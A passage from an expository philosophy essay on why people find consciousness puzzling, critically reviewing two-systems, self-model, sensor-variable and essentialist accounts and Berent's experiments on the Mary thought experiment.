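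But the observation about computers is weak evidence. People may hesitate to say that a printer is in pain just because they think printers have no feelings. A better test would use something people regard as both a mechanism and having feelings, such as a patient's hand during surgery under local anaesthetic. The surgeon has to think about both the tendons and whether she is hurting the patient. If the stances conflict, switching between them should slow her down more, or cause more errors, than switching between the tendons and the patient's weekend plans.

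Jack and colleagues illustrate the origin of dualism with a robot called René, after Descartes. His designers give him one system for physical objects and mechanical reasoning, and another for dealing with other robots and representing his own internal states. The second system does both jobs because René resembles the other robots, so he can use what he knows about himself to predict them, and vice versa. He has only limited access to his own workings. He develops concepts in each system but has no way to relate one set to the other. He learns to recognise many of his internal states but can't classify any of them in mechanical terms. Jack and colleagues think René would be inclined to believe that his states and physical objects belong to different worlds. Even if someone persuaded him that his states are physical, he would hardly understand how that could be true.

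René illustrates well how a machine might become a dualist, but two features of his design could explain it. His concepts of minds and of mechanisms develop separately, and he represents his own states without detecting how they work. The self-model account relies on the second feature. A robot with a single system for everything, but equally limited access to itself, might be just as puzzled. If René kept his two systems but could read his own circuit diagrams with either of them, he could probably work out which circuit was which state. The thought experiment also doesn't separate feelings from beliefs, because René's second system handles all of his internal states, so it supports Bloom's view as much as the phenomenal stance.

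### Opposing domains in the brain

Jack's later work connects the stances to two large brain networks. As Friedman and Jack describe them, the *default mode network* is active when people try to understand their own or someone else's emotions and mental states. The *task-positive network* is active during non-social tasks that need sustained attention, including mathematics, logic and reasoning about mechanisms. When one network becomes more active, the other tends to become less active.

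According to the *opposing domains hypothesis*, this relationship makes the mind-body problem so hard to resolve. When we take the phenomenal stance, activity in the default mode network rises above its baseline and activity in the task-positive network falls below its baseline. The physical stance involves the reverse. The intentional stance can raise activity in both networks at once, which would explain why we find it easy to combine with thinking about mechanisms. Friedman and Jack conclude that the brain's organisation prevents us from fully integrating our concepts of experience and mechanism.

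To support the division of labour between the networks, they cite work including a 2013 study by Jack and several colleagues. The study used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity, to compare social and mechanical tasks with rest. Without the comparison with rest, researchers could see that the default mode network was more active in the social task than in the mechanical one, but not whether the social task had raised its activity or the mechanical task had lowered it.

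Rest isn't a neutral condition, however, because people lying in a scanner with nothing to do often think about themselves and other people. A mechanical puzzle might therefore lower activity in the default mode network just by interrupting those thoughts. If a social task lowers activity in the task-positive network below its resting level, that is better evidence of suppression, because people at rest aren't solving problems that the task could interrupt.

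Friedman and Jack also cite studies in which the two networks' activity was negatively correlated while people rested, and similar findings in other mammals and under anaesthesia. They infer that the relationship doesn't come from culture or the demands of an experiment. But a negative correlation doesn't show that one network suppresses the other, since a third system that directs attention inward or outward could also produce it. Neuroscientists also dispute what such correlations show, partly because some analyses remove noise by subtracting the brain's average signal from each region's signal. The remaining signals then sum to zero at every moment, so when some go up others must go down, even if no region suppresses any other.

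Even if the networks do suppress each other, it would follow only that people have trouble thinking about feelings and mechanisms *at the same time*, not that they take them to be different things. Similarly, people who look at the duck-rabbit drawing know that it is one drawing, even though they can't see it as a duck and a rabbit at once.

A defender of the hypothesis could answer that we can also think of the drawing in a third way, as lines on paper, which shows us how one thing can be both. We have nothing like that for pain and the brain. Nagel makes the related point that we understand a claim that one thing is another only if we have some idea of how the two terms could refer to the same thing. He compares physicalism today to a pre-Socratic philosopher's hypothetical claim that matter is energy. This answer improves the hypothesis, but now the lack of a theory explains much of the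 puzzlement. Someone who lacked the theory might be just as puzzled even if her two networks never interfered with each other.

Friedman and Jack think the same tension also explains why people can't settle whether we have free will, or when it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save many. That may be right, but it raises a further doubt about the hypothesis. People who are torn over whether to sacrifice someone don't conclude that there are two kinds of victim. If the same conflict leads to dualism in one case and indecision in another, something besides the conflict has to explain the dualism.

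The task-positive network is also active in much more than physical reasoning. It is active in mathematics, so the hypothesis might seem to predict a gap between feelings and numbers. But patients readily rate their pain out of ten without wondering how a feeling could have a number. Friedman and Jack also say that creative thinking engages both networks at once. If so, it isn't clear why people couldn't engage both while thinking about the mind and the brain.

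Some of these problems come from inferring thought too quickly from brain activity, and Jack and colleagues admit that their brief analysis "raises as many questions as it answers". A behavioural test would be more direct. Byrd mentions in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness*, a summary of a talk by Jack, that it should be possible to sway people's intuitions by priming either system. If so, people who had just comforted a friend should find it harder to believe that pain is a brain process than people who had just repaired a bicycle. A difference like that would link dualism to the two systems, which brain scans alone don't do.

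### Fast and slow judgements about what is conscious

Fiala, Arico and Nichols (2011) base their account on how we decide that something is conscious. Chalmers summarises it as a conflict between a fast, automatic system and a slow, controlled one, which produce different judgments about consciousness. The fast system detects agents from cues such as eyes and movement that responds to what we do. When a friend winces, we see at once that she is in pain. If we then read a description of her brain, we may slowly work out that it describes the basis of her pain. But the description contains none of the cues, so the fast system doesn't respond, and the brain doesn't strike us as something that could feel pain.

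This fits a famous example from Leibniz, which Jack and colleagues quote. In 1714 he imagined a machine that could think and perceive, enlarged until a person could walk into it as if into a mill. Inside, she would find only parts pushing on one another, and nothing to explain a perception. Fiala, Arico and Nichols could say that the machine seems unconscious to the visitor because, once inside, she can no longer see a face or anything that responds to her. She might change her mind if she walked out and the machine turned to look at her.

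But the absence of cues can't be the whole explanation. We have no trouble believing the sentence "Anna has a migraine", even though reading it shows us no eyes or movement. If we believe it because it makes us imagine Anna's face, then a brain described to us should stop seeming unconscious once we learn that it is Anna's, and for most people it doesn't. The account also has trouble with zombies. A zombie has eyes and responds to us exactly as a person would, so the fast system should make it seem conscious. The account may well be right that we would find it hard to treat a zombie as unfeeling if we met one, but it doesn't explain why so many people can easily imagine that a zombie feels nothing.

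The account also has trouble with a person's own pain. Someone with a toothache doesn't notice it by looking for eyes or responsive movement. If she looks at a scan of her brain, the absence of those cues might explain why the scan doesn't seem to show anything that hurts, but it doesn't explain why the ache itself doesn't seem physical. The ache can seem nonphysical even when she isn't looking at a scan.

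The other accounts do somewhat better here, because sympathetic imagination and the default mode network apply to a person's own feelings as well as other people's. Still, Chalmers thinks the independence of our concepts doesn't explain the most important part, which is why our minds seem to contain these qualities at all. A woman who had never thought about brains, and so had no second concept to compare with the first, could still find that her toothache had a quality she couldn't put into words. To explain that, we would have to know how she represents the ache when she introspects.

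## The case for a built-in model of one's own mind

The self-model account attributes the puzzling quality of a toothache to the way a person represents her own states. Chalmers treats such representations as a design problem. A robot built to perceive, act and talk would need some parts, such as those that monitor its own states, that might also lead it to talk about its mind as puzzled people do. Chalmers already had this idea in 1990, when he wrote a note to *Consciousness and Cognition* that imagines two computers talking. One can't explain its strange feeling of having thoughts of its own, and the other admits to leaning towards dualism.

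### A robot that sees red

McDermott writes that he might be able to build a computer that tells red things from green ones, but that at first glance neither colour would seem to look "a certain way" to the computer. The self-model account tries to explain why a machine might report that colours look a certain way to it, without trying to show that they do.

Imagine a robot whose camera has separate channels for red, green and blue light, which read 200, 40 and 30 when it points the camera at a tomato. Its vision software converts these numbers into positions on three scales: red to green, blue to yellow, and dark to bright. The tomato is near the red end of the first scale, so the robot can sort it from limes.

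The robot also has to keep track of what its own vision is doing. In poor light, it may need to record that it seems to be seeing something red without concluding that there is a tomato. So a second program, the monitor, stores a label, RED, for the current state of the vision software. The label contains only a position on the three colour scales. The monitor has no access to the circuits, and the vision software has already overwritten the channel readings. Storing such details would take up memory for no benefit, because the robot only needs to detect whether it is seeing the same colour as before.

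If we ask the robot how it knows that there is a tomato in front of it, it can answer that it is seeing something round and red. If we then ask how it knows that it is seeing red, it would answer that it just knows, because it didn't infer the label from anything it can still consult. Chalmers describes a similar exchange with a computer that reports a green object. He suggests that if a system needs reasons for its claims, it will naturally treat a claim like "I am seeing red" as basic evidence.

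The robot could add that seeing red is more like seeing orange than seeing green, because its colour scales contain that information. But it couldn't say what the state is made of, how much it weighs or where in the machine it is, since the scales contain nothing about matter or space. If an engineer showed the robot its own circuit diagram, it could learn that RED always occurs when a certain circuit is active. It still couldn't work out the circuit from the label, or the label from the diagram. A robot that was working properly would therefore report a simple quality that it seemed to know directly and couldn't find in any description of its hardware.

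This is much closer to the explanatory gap than to the separable self. So far, the robot has no reason to think it could leave its body.

### The headless woman

Like the two-systems account, the self-model account has to explain how a lack of physical information about a state could make the state seem non-physical. In 1968 the philosopher David Armstrong compared our situation to a stage illusion in which a cloth covers a woman's head, and she looks headless because the audience doesn't see a head. Armstrong thought that in introspection, similarly, we don't perceive that consciousness is a brain process, and so we seem to perceive that it isn't one. In 1655 Thomas Hobbes had accused metaphysicians of a similar mistake, inferring that thinking doesn't need a body because one can consider thinking without considering a body.

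Chalmers objects that people often don't look headless when we can't see their heads. When a tall man at a concert blocks your view of the singer's face, she just looks partly hidden. Similarly, someone may have no idea how her computer runs a program, but the program doesn't seem non-physical to her the way consciousness does.

The stage illusion may provide part of the answer. The audience can't see that anything is covering the woman's head, because the cloth and the background are both black. At the concert, by contrast, you can see the man blocking your view. Introspection is more like the stage illusion, because the label RED has no gap where information about circuits ought to be. With the computer program, we know there is machinery inside the case.

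But a person can fail to notice an omission without denying what was omitted. If your address book has no phone number for Anna, you don't conclude that she has no phone. But if a timetable lists no train at three o'clock, you conclude that there isn't one, because you assume that the timetable is complete. To conclude that a mental state has no physical properties because its label contains no physical information, a person would have to assume that introspection is complete too. Philosophers use the term *revelation* for the sense that introspection shows us the full nature of an experience. Chalmers thinks this sense is especially relevant to why experiences seem irreducible, but he adds that someone still has to explain why we have it.

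The robot might become a dualist because it can't examine its own states any further. It can usually learn something new about the tomato by moving closer or cutting it open, but whenever it checks the state it labels RED, it gets the same label. It might conclude that there is nothing more to find. A more cautious robot would conclude that its monitor was limited, so opacity alone doesn't determine whether a robot becomes a dualist.

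### Simple qualities and simple relations

In his 2011 version, the philosopher Derk Pereboom proposes that introspection not only leaves out features of experiences but also misrepresents them, by attributing simple qualities to them that they don't have.

The idea comes from colour vision. The visual system has very little information about the physics of surfaces, but it needs to keep track of which objects are alike. It is more efficient to give similar objects the same quality, such as red, than to store how similar each object is to every other, which would take nearly half a million comparisons for a thousand objects. The philosopher Richard Hall calls colours of this kind "dummy properties", because the system works even if nothing has them. Introspection must similarly keep track of which mental states are alike, without any access to the brain processes involved, so it too might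 mark them with invented qualities.

On this version, an experience lacks a physical description but has one of another kind, in terms that don't appear anywhere in physics. Chalmers suggests that the qualities will seem irreducible because the system represents them independently of physical dimensions such as those of space. That can't be quite enough, since the robot might also represent an object's weight independently of its position, and weight still seems physical. But weight is connected to other physical facts, such as how hard an object is to lift and whether it makes a dent when it falls. If the robot's colour labels are connected mainly to one another, it will have much less reason to class colours as physical.

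Chalmers calls Pereboom's proposal promising but doubts that it fits what people find when they introspect. If you look at a tomato and try to attend to your experience instead, the only redness you seem to find is the tomato's. Many philosophers conclude that the experience seems to be an *awareness* of redness rather than something with a red quality of its own. In that case, vision has already supplied the quality, and it is unclear why introspection would add a second one.

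He therefore suggests that introspection adds a simple relation. When a robot sees a red square, light reaches the camera, software processes the signal, and the result changes what the robot is ready to do. The robot's self-model can replace this long causal story with a single relation, seeing. If the robot isn't sure that the square exists, its self-model can instead use awareness, a relation that doesn't require a real square. The robot then represents itself as standing in a simple relation to a simple quality, although the physical facts behind both are complicated.

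A relation needs something at each end, so the self-model would presumably represent the robot itself just as simply. This could begin to explain the idea of a separable self, which Pereboom's qualities don't. Other theorists, including Thomas Metzinger and Douglas Hofstadter, have used self-models mainly to explain illusions about the self. But a simple representation of the self need not represent it as able to leave the body. A chess program can use a single symbol for itself to record that it is playing white, without representing itself as able to leave the computer.

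### Awareness as a model of attention

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano focuses on one relation, attention, by which he means the process the brain uses to give some signals priority over others. An attention schema is a simplified model of that process, and he summarises his theory as "awareness is a model of attention". Chalmers takes this to mean that the brain represents a simple relation of awareness instead of the complicated relation of attending.

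Graziano's version is more specific than the others about what the model is for. The brain has a body schema, a rough model of the body's shape and position, which it uses to control movement. He argues that it needs a model of attention to control attention in the same way. (He also thinks that we use the attention schema to judge what other people are aware of.)

The main evidence from people's own awareness comes from cases in which they attend to something without being aware of it. An experimenter can flash an image and follow it so quickly with another that people report not having seen the first. The first image can still draw their attention, so that they respond faster to whatever appears next in the same place. Graziano and his colleagues reported that this attention is less steady over time than attention to an image that people notice. This fits the idea that awareness is a model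 that helps control attention, because control should suffer when the model leaves something out. However, the second image may also disrupt the brain's processing of the first, which could explain both the lack of awareness and the unsteady attention.

Chalmers doubts that consciousness is a model of attention and would rather call it a model of representation in general. Most people are surprised to hear that there is unconscious perception, which suggests that they take awareness to cover everything they perceive, whether or not they attend to it. Graziano could answer that a rough model of attention needn't match attention exactly. It counts as a model of attention because the brain uses it to control attention, and the experiments with unnoticed images are relevant to that claim.

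Chalmers's other objection matters more for dualism. Graziano sometimes writes that the model describes awareness as "ethereal", but according to Chalmers, Graziano doesn't really explain why it should. A model of a car's engine can leave out nearly every part without making the engine seem ethereal.

A defender could appeal to how attention behaves to explain why awareness seems non-physical. You can shift your attention from your thumb to the moon in an instant, and nothing seems to travel there or touch it. A model that tracked this would have to describe something that reaches distant objects without crossing the space between, which no solid object does. The model would then attribute a strange property to awareness, as well as leaving out ordinary ones. This strengthens Graziano's version, but it still doesn't explain why awareness seems non-physical. Magnets also act on things without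 touching them, and people find them odd without supposing that they are immaterial. The unsteady attention in the experiments is evidence that there is a model, but not about whether the model makes awareness seem ethereal.

### Tags that a system can't doubt

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz begins with a problem about perception. A glimpse of something long and thin in the grass could come from a snake or a stick. If you left a stick there an hour ago and have come back to see if it is still in place, the glimpse should make you confident that you are looking at the stick. Without that background, you might do better to jump back. So a system can't attach a fixed conclusion, or even a fixed degree of confidence, to each stimulus, because what it should conclude depends on what it already believes.

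Schwarz (2019), in *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts*, describes what he considers the standard solution in artificial intelligence, which is to add *sensor variables* to the system's model of the world. Each kind of stimulus sets these variables to a particular value, whatever else the system believes, and the system then adjusts its other beliefs in light of that value. The value needn't describe the electrical signal that produced it. *Imaginary Foundations* (Schwarz, 2018) points out that a robot that looks for mushrooms doesn't need to know any electrochemistry, and that a bare tag such as "A" or "B" would do.

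If T is the tag that has just arrived, the robot's new probability for any claim A is its old probability for A given T:

P_new(A) = P_old(A and T) / P_old(T)

Schwarz's example is a tablecloth in a dimly lit room. Suppose the robot thinks the cloth is equally likely to be red, green or blue. It expects tag T with probability 1/4 if the cloth is green, and with probability 1/8 if it is red or blue. Before it looks, the probability that the cloth is green and T arrives is 1/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. For red and for blue it is 1/24 each, so the total probability of T is 1/6. When T arrives, the probability of green rises to 1/12 divided by 1/6, or 1/2, and red and blue fall to 1/4 each.

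Now suppose the robot looks again from the same spot and T arrives again. If it treated this as independent evidence, its probability for green would rise to 2/3, and after enough glances it would be almost certain of the colour, even though the room is too dark to see properly. But it has a record of the first T, and it expects the same tag from the same spot whatever the colour is, so the second look barely changes its probability. A robot that recorded only its opinions about the cloth, and not the tags, could not tell that it had received the same tag twice.

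The robot never becomes certain of the cloth's colour, but it does become certain of T. The tag is logically independent of everything else in the robot's model, so no description of the cloth, the lamp or the robot's wiring implies that T will occur. Schwarz calls this extra dimension "imaginary", by analogy with imaginary numbers, because its purpose is to help update beliefs, not to represent a further feature of the world. The robot may have no way of knowing this, so it may seem to the robot that experience reveals, with complete certainty, a part of reality that physics leaves out.

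Several of the problem intuitions follow from this. If Mary's mind works this way, she can know every physical fact about colour vision and still not know which tag she will receive when she sees a rose, so she seems to learn something when she receives the tag. The physical facts are consistent with either the presence or absence of the tag, so she can conceive of zombies.

The model also explains a kind of certainty that is awkward for physicalists. You can be sure that you are not having the experience of skiing down a mountain, even if you might be wrong about almost everything else. The philosopher David Lewis thought that a physicalist had to deny this, because you can be in one brain state without knowing that you aren't in another. Schwarz answers that your current experience and the experience of skiing have incompatible tags, so you can rule out skiing without knowing anything about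 your brain.

Schwarz also uses the model to explain why experiences seem to *suit* their causes. It seems conceivable that in a world physically like ours, burning your fingers could feel the way seeing a red flower feels here, and vice versa. But such a world seems much stranger than one with different laws of physics. On his account, it is conceivable because no tag has a logical connection to its cause. It seems strange because the system starts out giving mismatched worlds almost no probability. It has to treat each tag as strong evidence for a narrow range of causes from the start, or perception would be useless.

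Schwarz grants that the model in *Imaginary Foundations* makes no direct claims about consciousness. There is evidence that experience doesn't simply follow the stimulation of the sense organs. For example, when each eye sees a different picture, people's experience switches between the two although the stimulation stays the same. Schwarz suggests that the tags record the results of later processing. There is also a practical reason for this. An eye with a million receptors, each able to distinguish ten kinds of light, has 10^1,000,000 possible states, far too many for a system to store what each one indicates. The brain first has to compress them into edges, shapes and colours. It may then use the same colour features to describe objects, which would help explain why redness seems to belong to the tomato as well as to the experience.

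A more serious limitation of Schwarz's account is that the system doesn't have to represent *itself*. Schwarz doesn't assume that it has introspective access to its tags, and a system could use them to update its beliefs without being able to report them, just as people can't report most of what their visual system does. To explain why anyone would be puzzled, he also has to assume that the tags affect what the system judges about its own experiences. A self-model is therefore still needed, and sensor variables are best seen as a reason for it to contain simple labels that the system can't doubt.

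### Why experiences are harder to give up than colours

If introspection invents qualities as colour vision does, people should react the same way when told that either kind of quality isn't real. But people give up their belief in the redness of tomatoes much more readily than their belief in the quality of a toothache. The philosopher François Kammerer asks why people resist *illusionism*, the view that consciousness is or involves an introspective illusion, so strongly. Chalmers calls this the resistance problem and thinks it affects his own proposal as well as Pereboom's.

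Kammerer thinks people resist the idea that consciousness is an illusion because of how we conceive of illusions. We think of an illusory oasis as affecting us just as a real one would, except that there is no oasis. An illusory pain would then have to affect us just as a real pain does, which includes hurting. So an illusory pain sounds contradictory. Chalmers agrees that this accounts for some of the resistance. But people resist just as strongly when they are told simply that they have no conscious experiences, with no mention of illusions.

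Schwarz's model suggests an answer that doesn't depend on the word. The robot can revise its opinion about the tablecloth but not its certainty about the tag, because the model's updating rule never lowers a probability of 1. If people are like this, they can stop believing that tomatoes are red when they learn some physics, but no amount of neuroscience will persuade them that they weren't in pain.

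However, a person can be certain of being in pain without being certain that pain is non-physical, and Schwarz himself accepts only the first. His model therefore predicts more resistance to the claim that there are no pains than to the claim that pains are brain states. This fits what is known about philosophers' views. More than half of those surveyed by Bourget and Chalmers endorsed physicalism, whereas Chalmers describes illusionists as a small minority. But philosophers' considered views are only indirect evidence about intuitions, and other explanations of the resistance might make the same prediction.

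### Acquaintance

Chalmers thinks the best response to several of these difficulties may be that we have a *sense of acquaintance* with our experiences. They seem directly present to us, and introspection seems to reveal their nature. He thinks we may lack this sense when we introspect a belief, which would help answer the belief objection.

In *Disillusioned*, Balog replies that this brings consciousness back into an explanation that was supposed to do without it. She gives the example of someone who hates red carnations and refuses one. If we explain his refusal without mentioning the flower's colour, we will wrongly predict that he refuses pink carnations too. Similarly, she argues, if we explain our puzzlement without mentioning consciousness or acquaintance, we will wrongly predict the same puzzlement about states that aren't conscious.

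Balog's example of such a state involves imaginary people she calls yogis, who can recognise some of their own brain states directly even though there is nothing it is like to be in them. Because their concepts of these states are separate from their physical concepts and reveal no mechanism, these concepts seem to fit Chalmers's account. Yet she thinks yogis wouldn't be puzzled and would readily admit that they have no idea what these states are. Chalmers considers an earlier version of the example in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*. He also thinks yogis wouldn't be puzzled, since a yogi would have nothing left to ask once she learned which brain state triggered her judgements.

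But yogis differ from us in ways that we can describe without mentioning consciousness. Balog leaves perception out of her version of Chalmers's account, so yogis don't attribute qualities that vary along scales, as colours do. They also judge that they don't know the nature of the states they recognise, whereas people tend to judge that they know exactly what pain is. A self-model could produce this tendency in people. If yogis had both features, it would no longer be obvious that they would remain unpuzzled. Still, Balog's argument shows that these features need their own explanation, and so far proponents of the self-model account have only offered suggestions about why a system would treat its introspective labels as complete.

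### What a realist can accept

A person can accept the whole mechanism and still think consciousness is real. Chalmers intends his version to be neutral on that question. An illusionist can take it to describe how the illusion of consciousness arises, and a realist how real consciousness seems to us when we introspect. Graziano also resists the label "illusionist".

Realists face an additional demand. Chalmers argues that if a brain process is the basis of consciousness, it should play a central part in producing our judgements about consciousness, since otherwise it would be very strange for those judgements to match consciousness. He thinks this is a challenge for integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness depends on how much a system integrates information. The theory allows two systems to carry out the same computations, one with high integration and the other with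 none. Both would report being conscious, so integration doesn't seem to explain the reports. Mørch's *The Phenomenal Powers View and the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* defends a realist view that may avoid making the match a coincidence.

*Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap* presents a further problem for physicalists who think that Mary really does learn something when she sees red. It is a dilemma about any feature of our thinking that is supposed to explain her discovery. If we can conceive of a zombie without that feature, physics doesn't fully explain the feature. If we can't, then Mary's zombie twin has it too, but the twin doesn't seem to learn what Mary learns, so the feature doesn't explain Mary's discovery. Balog replies that the first option is harmless, because the special way we think about experience would leave such an explanatory gap even if physicalism were true.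 The dilemma doesn't affect someone who wants only to explain why people *judge* that Mary learns something, because a self-model that her zombie twin shared could explain that judgement.

Schwarz combines parts of both views. He thinks the special non-physical properties are an illusion, but that people who say they are in pain are usually right. If members of a community use a certain sentence whenever burnt fingers set their sensor variables in a certain way, a member with burnt fingers who says it is using it correctly, and Schwarz is inclined to call the statement true.

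Haze (2023) builds on this idea in *Modal Inertness and the Zombie Argument*, suggesting that reports of experience, like the command "Shut the door!", don't describe the world. If so, we can add "and nobody is in pain" to a complete physical description of our world without describing a different world, so physicalists can agree that zombies are possible. A critic may insist that "someone is conscious" does describe the world. Haze replies that if we understand it that way, we have no reason to believe it, and we are all zombies.

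## Which mental states seem non-physical

Suppose you believe that Jack stole the tarts. You may not be thinking about Jack, and there may be nothing it is like to have this belief, but other people can still attribute it to you and use it to predict what you will do. They do this by mindreading, which is also how they realise that you are in pain when they see you stub your toe. So if people are dualists because they have separate systems for mindreading and folk physics, your belief should seem as non-physical to them as your pain. Papineau, who gives the example, claims that it doesn't seem to us that such a belief must exist in something non-physical. He concludes that dualist intuitions depend on how we think about feelings in particular.

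Papineau relies here on his own sense of what people find intuitive. In *The “Hard Problem of Consciousness” Arises from Human Psychology*, Berent (2023) asked people and found that knowledge seems *less* bodily to them than perception. Either Papineau is wrong about people's intuitions, or he and Berent have different intuitions in mind.

### Why simple self-models face the same objection

Chalmers raises the belief objection against self-model accounts too. He has heard people suggest that any system that models its own states will find them puzzling. He thinks this is clearly false, because we represent our own beliefs, such as the belief that Canberra is in Australia, without any comparable puzzlement. We can't introspect the mechanisms behind a belief any more than those behind a pain. Our concept of belief also seems independent of our physical concepts. And we usually know what we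 believe without inferring it, just as the robot in the last section knew that it was seeing red.

The philosopher Andy Clark attributed the difference to our access to our senses. When we perceive something, we can tell directly that we are seeing it and not smelling it, and Clark argued that a system with this kind of access will represent its experience as having a quality. But we can also tell directly whether we believe that it will rain or only hope so, and Chalmers doesn't see why knowing which sense we are using should make an experience seem to have a quality if knowing which attitude we have doesn't do the same for beliefs and hopes.

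He considers several answers on behalf of the self-model account. One is that introspection needs simple qualities for sensations but not for beliefs. To keep track of pains and colour experiences, a system needs a set of labels like the robot's RED. A belief that the cat is on the mat has a content with parts, and the system can already represent cats, mats and one thing being on another. It can represent the belief as a relation to that content, without any new qualities. Unlike Bloom's account, the self-model account then gives a reason to expect beliefs and pains to seem different. However, this answer works best if experiences seem to have qualities of their own, which many philosophers deny.

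If the self-model instead represents awareness as a simple relation, it is unclear why it wouldn't represent believing the same way. Chalmers suggests that what a belief does may be easier to represent. We roughly know, for example, that someone who believes it is raining and wants to stay dry takes an umbrella. Alternatively, the strongest intuitions may require both a simple relation and a simple quality, a combination that perception has and belief doesn't.

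He finds the sense of acquaintance the most promising answer, since we have it with our experiences but arguably not with our beliefs. It includes revelation, which is the sense that introspection shows us an experience's full nature, and a sense that the experience is immediately present to us. This sense of presence would help explain why we are so certain that we are in pain.

This describes the difference, but we still need to know why a system would treat its representation of a pain as complete and its representation of a belief as incomplete. One reason might be that there is usually more to find out about a belief than about a sensation. If you ask yourself why you think Jack stole the tarts, you may remember the crumbs on his collar, and you can then ask what follows from his guilt. If you attend to a toothache for longer, you mostly find the same ache. A system that learned from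 this could come to treat its representations of sensations, but not those of beliefs, as complete.

Some people report a non-sensory experience of thinking, which complicates the contrast between thoughts and feelings, although Chalmers considers this experience less common and less striking than sensory experience. If the contrast depends on how introspection represents feelings, these people should find their thoughts more puzzling than other people do.

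### A bodily essence

Berent explains people's reactions to Mary, the colour scientist who has never seen colour, by combining intuitive dualism with *essentialism*, the belief that a hidden essence makes a living thing what it is. People consider a change to an animal or person significant if it affects this essence, so they think a raccoon painted to look like a skunk is still a raccoon. Berent cites evidence that people locate the essence in the body. For example, when they learn that depression is in the brain, they are more likely to consider it innate, unchangeable and part of a person's true self.

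In Berent's view, intuitive dualism comes in degrees. The mind as a whole seems less bodily than arms and legs, but some mental states seem less bodily than others. Seeing seems bodily because we do it with our eyes, while knowledge seems to belong nowhere in the body. When Mary leaves her room and sees a red rose, people therefore think the experience affects her bodily essence and judge that it has transformed her. Her earlier knowledge of colour science seems less bodily, so they don't see it as transformative.

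This reverses a natural explanation of Mary's case, that her experience seems significant because it seems non-physical. Berent calls that explanation the ontological account and attributes it to Chalmers, though she acknowledges adding some psychological assumptions of her own. She argues that if it is right, people who find Mary's experience more transformative should find it less bodily, or the two judgments should be unrelated. Her own account predicts that they should find it more bodily.

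Berent's view bears on the belief objection. If Berent is right, philosophers favour perceptions as examples of consciousness because perceptions seem bodily and therefore important, not because they seem especially non-physical.

### Mary, Susan and Jack

Berent tested this in five online experiments with adult native English speakers. They answered on scales from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "cannot tell".

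In one experiment, one group of participants read about Mary, who first knows about colour and then perceives it. Another group read about Susan, a celebrated painter of red roses who has a perfect feel for mixing and using colours but has never studied how colour works. Susan then takes a crash course in the science of colour and becomes consciously aware of its principles.

Participants rated how transformative the new experience was. They also rated how much the woman's brain scan before the experience would differ from that of a twin without her expertise, and how much her own scan would change after the experience. Berent used the two brain-scan ratings to measure how bodily each state seemed.

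The 57 people in the analysis rated Mary's experience as more transformative than Susan's, by about two standard deviations, and only Mary's was reliably above the midpoint. They also thought Mary's experience was more likely to show up in a scan than either her earlier knowledge or Susan's new knowledge. Those who found Mary's experience more transformative tended to think it more likely to show up, with a correlation of 0.48, but there was no such correlation for Susan.

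An earlier experiment, with 25 people in the analysis, compared Mary with Jack, a billiards champion who has a perfect feel for how the balls move and then learns the laws of motion. Participants rated Jack's new knowledge as not transformative and thought his old skill was more likely than the physics to show up in a scan. Berent suggests that the skill seemed bodily because it involves moving the limbs.

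These results are evidence of a difference in degree, which is all Berent's account requires. They don't show that people think knowledge is outside the brain. The average scan ratings for Susan's and Jack's new knowledge were close to the midpoint, so participants were unsure on average.

Mary also uses her eyes when she sees the rose, and perhaps that alone makes her experience seem bodily. Another experiment, with 29 people in the analysis, controlled for this. In its story, a scientist plans to scan Mary's brain the first time she encounters colour. In one version, he flashes a picture of a red rose so briefly that she would say she had seen nothing, although she recognises the word "rose" more readily afterwards. In the other, she sees the picture clearly.

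Participants rated the clear picture as more transformative (by about one standard deviation) and more likely to show up in her brain (by about 0.8 standard deviations). For the flashed picture, neither rating differed reliably from the midpoint. The two ratings were again correlated for the conscious experience, at 0.51, but not reliably for the unconscious one.

This weakens the claim that people always regard consciousness as separate from the body. But it is also a problem for Berent's explanation that seeing seems bodily because it involves the eyes. Mary sees the flashed picture with her eyes too, so something else must make seeing the clear one seem more bodily.

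A simpler possibility is that people expect bigger changes to leave bigger traces in the brain. A reviewer of Berent's paper raised a similar concern, that gaining a new kind of perception might seem more dramatic than gaining knowledge. Berent replies that nobody has explained how a more dramatic change would make an experience seem more bodily, and that the experiment with the flashed picture doesn't involve a comparison with knowledge. But a more dramatic change could seem more bodily because people expect it to leave a bigger trace in the brain. The same assumption applies to the pictures, because seeing a rose clearly is a bigger event than not noticing one. It would also explain why the two ratings go together.

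Berent could test this by comparing an important piece of knowledge, such as learning that one was adopted, with a trivial perception, such as tasting a new flavour of crisps. If perceptions seem more transformative because they seem more bodily, people should say that tasting the crisps changes a person more.

### Is dualism behind these judgements?

Berent's fourth experiment tested whether judgements about Mary are linked to intuitive dualism. The 56 people included in the analysis answered the questions about the flashed and clear pictures, then judged 80 psychological traits. Half of the traits were *epistemic*, meaning they were about knowledge and belief. Participants judged whether a replica of someone's body would have 40 of the traits, and whether the other 40 would persist in an afterlife, which Berent told them to assume exists.

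Participants thought epistemic traits were less likely than others to appear in the replica but more likely to survive death. This result is better evidence against Papineau than the brain-scan ratings, because it doesn't depend on what people think a scanner can detect. If dualist intuitions are about what could exist without the body, people do seem to have them about knowledge and beliefs, and more strongly than about perceptions.

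The link to Mary is weaker, with a correlation of 0.32. Participants who found her conscious experience more transformative were also more likely to expect non-epistemic traits to appear in the replica. In her 2024 paper, Berent says this result shows that people with stronger dualist intuitions find Mary's experience more transformative.

Someone who thinks the mind is entirely physical will expect a replica to have all of the original's traits, including the non-epistemic ones, so expecting non-epistemic traits doesn't make someone a dualist. A dualist differs in expecting the replica to lack the original's knowledge and beliefs. If dualism made Mary's experience seem transformative, people who found it more transformative should have been less likely to expect epistemic traits in the replica. The correlation was slightly positive, at 0.18, and not statistically significant. Judgements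 about the afterlife weren't significantly related to how transformative Mary's experience seemed either. A better measure of dualism would be the difference between a person's answers for the two kinds of trait. Berent acknowledges in the original paper that the experiment can't show that dualism causes judgements about Mary.

Berent's last experiment concerned essentialism. If only living things have essences, an artificial system shouldn't seem transformed by its first experience of colour. The 28 people in the analysis rated Mary's experience as transformative, but not a matching AI system's. This may be because they thought the system lacks an essence, or because they thought it doesn't experience anything and so had nothing to gain. Berent accepts that none of the five experiments specifically shows that essentialism is responsible.

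### What the brain-scan question measures

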